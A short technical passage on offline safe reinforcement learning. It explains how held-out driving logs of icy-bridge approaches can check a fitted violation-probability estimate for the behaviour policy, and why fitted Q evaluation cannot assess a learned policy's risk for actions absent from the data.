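Recorded data can test a fitted value without deployment if the value is for the behaviour policy. Researchers could set aside some trajectories, estimate that policy's violation probability from the rest, and compare the predictions with what happened. If the held-out data contain 10,000 separate approaches to icy bridges with a predicted risk of 2 per cent, about 200 should end in a violation. Researchers could also compare a worst-violation value with the average worst violation on the held-out trajectories. With a graded signal, this second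 check would reveal errors caused by where the Bellman update takes the average under real noise, which DSRL scores cannot do.

The learned policy is harder to check because it takes different actions from the drivers. Fitted Q evaluation can estimate its expected cost, but only where the data cover those actions. If drivers never crossed the bridge at 80 km/h, no analysis of their logs alone can measure how often a van would slide at that speed.
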